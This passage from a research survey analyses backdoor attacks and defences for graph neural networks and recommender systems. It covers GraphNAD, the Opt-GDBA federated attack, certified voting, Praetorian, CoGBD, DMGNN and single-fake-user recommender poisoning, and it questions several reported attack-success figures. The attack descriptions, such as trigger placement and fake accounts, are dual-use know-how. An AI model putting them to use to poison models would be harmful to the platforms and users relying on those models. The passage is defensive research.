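Here $F_{v,i}$ is the i-th entry of node v's vector in that layer. Suppose a graph has two nodes of interest, one with degree 2 and the vector (1, 2), and one with degree 4, the highest in the graph, and the vector (3, 1). Their values are 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and 1 × 10 = 10. GraphNAD rescales each map to length 1, which gives (0.24, 0.97) if we ignore the other nodes. If the teacher's map is (0.6, 0.8), the student's penalty is the distance between the two maps, about 0.40. In a backdoored model, the trigger nodes have especially high values, and squaring makes them stand out more. Another penalty pushes the student's changes from one layer to the next toward the teacher's.

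The results for GIN, with the random subgraph of Zhang and colleagues as one of the attacks, look excellent:

| Dataset | Attack | ASR before → after | Clean accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | Random subgraph | 96.3% → 1.5% | 68.4% → 71.3% |
| PROTEINS | GTA | 95.5% → 1.5% | 73.3% → 72.6% |
| COLLAB | Random subgraph | 77.5% → 0.7% | 79.5% → 75.1% |
| COLLAB | GTA | 92.4% → 0.5% | 80.4% → 77.6% |
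| AIDS | Random subgraph | 80.9% → 0.6% | 97.9% → 97.1% |
| AIDS | GTA | 100% → 0.6% | 99.3% → 99.3% |
| Fingerprint | Random subgraph | 91.7% → 0.8% | 61.6% → 59.8% |
| Fingerprint | GTA | 99.1% → 3.5% | 60.3% → 59.0% |

The attack success rates (ASRs) on PROTEINS are surprisingly low, because a model that no longer responded to the trigger would still give some graphs the target label by mistake. About 60% of the graphs in PROTEINS belong to the non-target class. If the repaired model treats triggered graphs like clean ones, an ASR of 1.5% means that it labels nearly all of that class correctly. With an overall accuracy of 72.6%, it would then have to mislabel about two-thirds of the target class. Either the repair has made the model rarely predict the target class, or the trigger now pushes graphs away from it. Testing the repaired model on the same graphs without triggers would show which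 explanation is right.

The researchers also tested GraphNAD against a version of GTA that trains its triggers to produce normal-looking attention maps. It still reduced the ASR to between 0% and 8%. Accuracy fell by ten points on PROTEINS and twelve on COLLAB, although the researchers describe the loss as minimal.

A defender without clean graphs from the right dataset can use similar public ones. Repairing the AIDS models with molecules from two other collections, NCI1 and NCI109, left an attack success rate of 0% to 18%. But in three of the six cases, accuracy fell to about 81% or 82%. Since 80% of the AIDS graphs belong to one class, a model that always predicted that class would do nearly as well.

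### A guarantee for federated graph classifiers

In federated training, nobody can inspect the other participants' graphs. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) first strengthens an older attack, in which each malicious participant inserts its own random subgraph at random places. The new attack, Opt-GDBA, trains a generator that scores each node's importance from its features and edges, puts the trigger on the most important nodes, and then designs the trigger's edges and features. On six datasets, its backdoor accuracy (which corresponds to the ASR) was 30% to 46% higher than the older attack's, and it exceeded 90% on almost all of them. Defences that try to detect or remove the backdoor had little effect.

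Their own defence works at test time, on a model that may contain a backdoor. A fixed rule divides each test graph into subgraphs that share no nodes or edges. The model labels each subgraph, and a majority vote decides the label of the whole graph. If seven of nine subgraphs are labelled "toxic" and two "non-toxic", an attacker must change three votes to flip the result, because changing two still leaves "toxic" ahead by 5 to 4. In general, changing m votes cannot flip a label whose lead is larger than 2m.

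This guarantee is certain, because the division involves no chance, whereas the one from random subsampling is 99.9% certain. It also covers changes to node features, not only edges. For an arbitrary trigger that changes 20 nodes or edges in total, the share of clean graphs with a guaranteed correct label was close to the model's normal accuracy in some cases and moderately lower in others. Twenty edge changes cover any rewiring of six nodes (15 pairs) but not of seven (21 pairs), which is an improvement on four nodes but still small compared with many triggers.

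Small graphs are probably the hardest to protect. If each changed node or edge can affect one vote, tolerating 20 changes requires a lead of at least 41 votes, and therefore at least 41 subgraphs. The average protein in PROTEINS has 39 nodes, so each subgraph would contain about one node, and it is hard to tell what a protein does from a single node.

Yang, Li and colleagues also report certified backdoor accuracy, which they define as the share of triggered graphs that provably receive the target label. It is 0 on all six datasets, and they conclude that the defence fully mitigates their attack. A graph can receive the target label without such proof, so the ordinary ASR with the defence in place would be easier to compare with other results.

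### Node-level defences that might extend to graphs

Two defences from May 2026 have near-perfect reported results on node classification but have not been tested on whole graphs. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents Praetorian, which gives every node two scores. One measures how well a trained network can reconstruct the node's features from its surroundings, because repeated triggers are easy to memorise. The other measures how much the neighbours' predicted labels change when the defender hides the node's features. Over four attacks and four datasets, Praetorian reduced the average ASR from 85% to 0.55%, compared with 62% for similarity pruning. An attacker who used a single trigger node and truthful labels achieved an ASR of at most 18.1%.

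Pan and Chen's defence, CoGBD, also reconstructs features but treats the nodes that are hardest to reconstruct as suspicious, the opposite of Praetorian's rule. It kept the ASR at or below 7.3% against all four attacks tested. Both rules can work because attacks use different kinds of trigger. GTA's trigger nodes look nothing like their neighbours, whereas Praetorian's reconstruction score was most useful against DPGBA, whose triggers imitate real data. A version for whole graphs would have to be designed for the kind of trigger expected or, like Praetorian, combine two signals.

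Praetorian's second score seems easier to adapt. The defender could hide each node in turn and measure the change in the whole graph's label. But the readout dilutes one node's influence, so the defender might have to hide several nodes together, and a 75-node graph has 67,525 possible groups of three. CoGBD could probably find BadImplant's triggers in image graphs, because the triggers' random colours and positions don't match their neighbours. It would have little information to use on Reddit, where nodes have no features.

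*DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) searches for the smallest part of a node's surroundings whose removal changes its predicted label, then deletes the part that most resembles a trigger. The paper reports an ASR of about 5% and an accuracy loss of at most 3.5%, again only for nodes. The same search would work on a whole graph, but a clean molecule may also have a small group of atoms that decides its label. The defender would have to check whether the same group changes the labels of many otherwise different molecules.

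### Finding one fake user

Li and colleagues tested no defence against SNT-BA, so no experiment shows whether a platform could detect its single fake user. The closest measured result comes from AlignPoison, where a shilling detector found hardly any of the fake purchase histories.

Detectors built against shilling would probably have trouble finding a single fake account. A shilling attack often needs hundreds or thousands of accounts, and detectors can find them by their similar purchases, but a lone account has no such group to match. Its 20 purchases are also fewer than an average Gowalla user's. Even a good detector would raise too many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of Gowalla's 29,858 users, the platform would have to investigate about 300 honest people to find one fake.

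If a fake user's vector is unusually long, it is a better clue than the user's purchases. The platform could look for such vectors and also cap the length of every user's vector, which would limit the damage without having to identify fake users. In the earlier example of an item with 100 buyers, a fake user with a vector of length 1 would have less than 2% of the effect it needs. Items with few buyers would get less protection, because they are easier to move.

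A platform could also borrow Praetorian's idea and recompute recommendations without each new account. On Gowalla, SNT-BA's fake user fills most of the target users' top-ten lists, so removing it should change those lists far more than removing a real customer would. The platform can run this check outside the model, where a contractor who planted the backdoor can't disable it.

Voting might work even better. The platform could divide its users at random into three groups, compute the item vectors separately from each group's purchases, and recommend an item only if it ranks highly in at least two of the three results. A fake user would belong to one group and could change only one result. SNT-BA's small trigger, its main advantage over shilling, would therefore make it the easiest attack for this defence to stop. To get around the vote, an attacker would need a second account in another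 group. The drawback is that each result used to make recommendations for honest customers would be based on only a third of the data.
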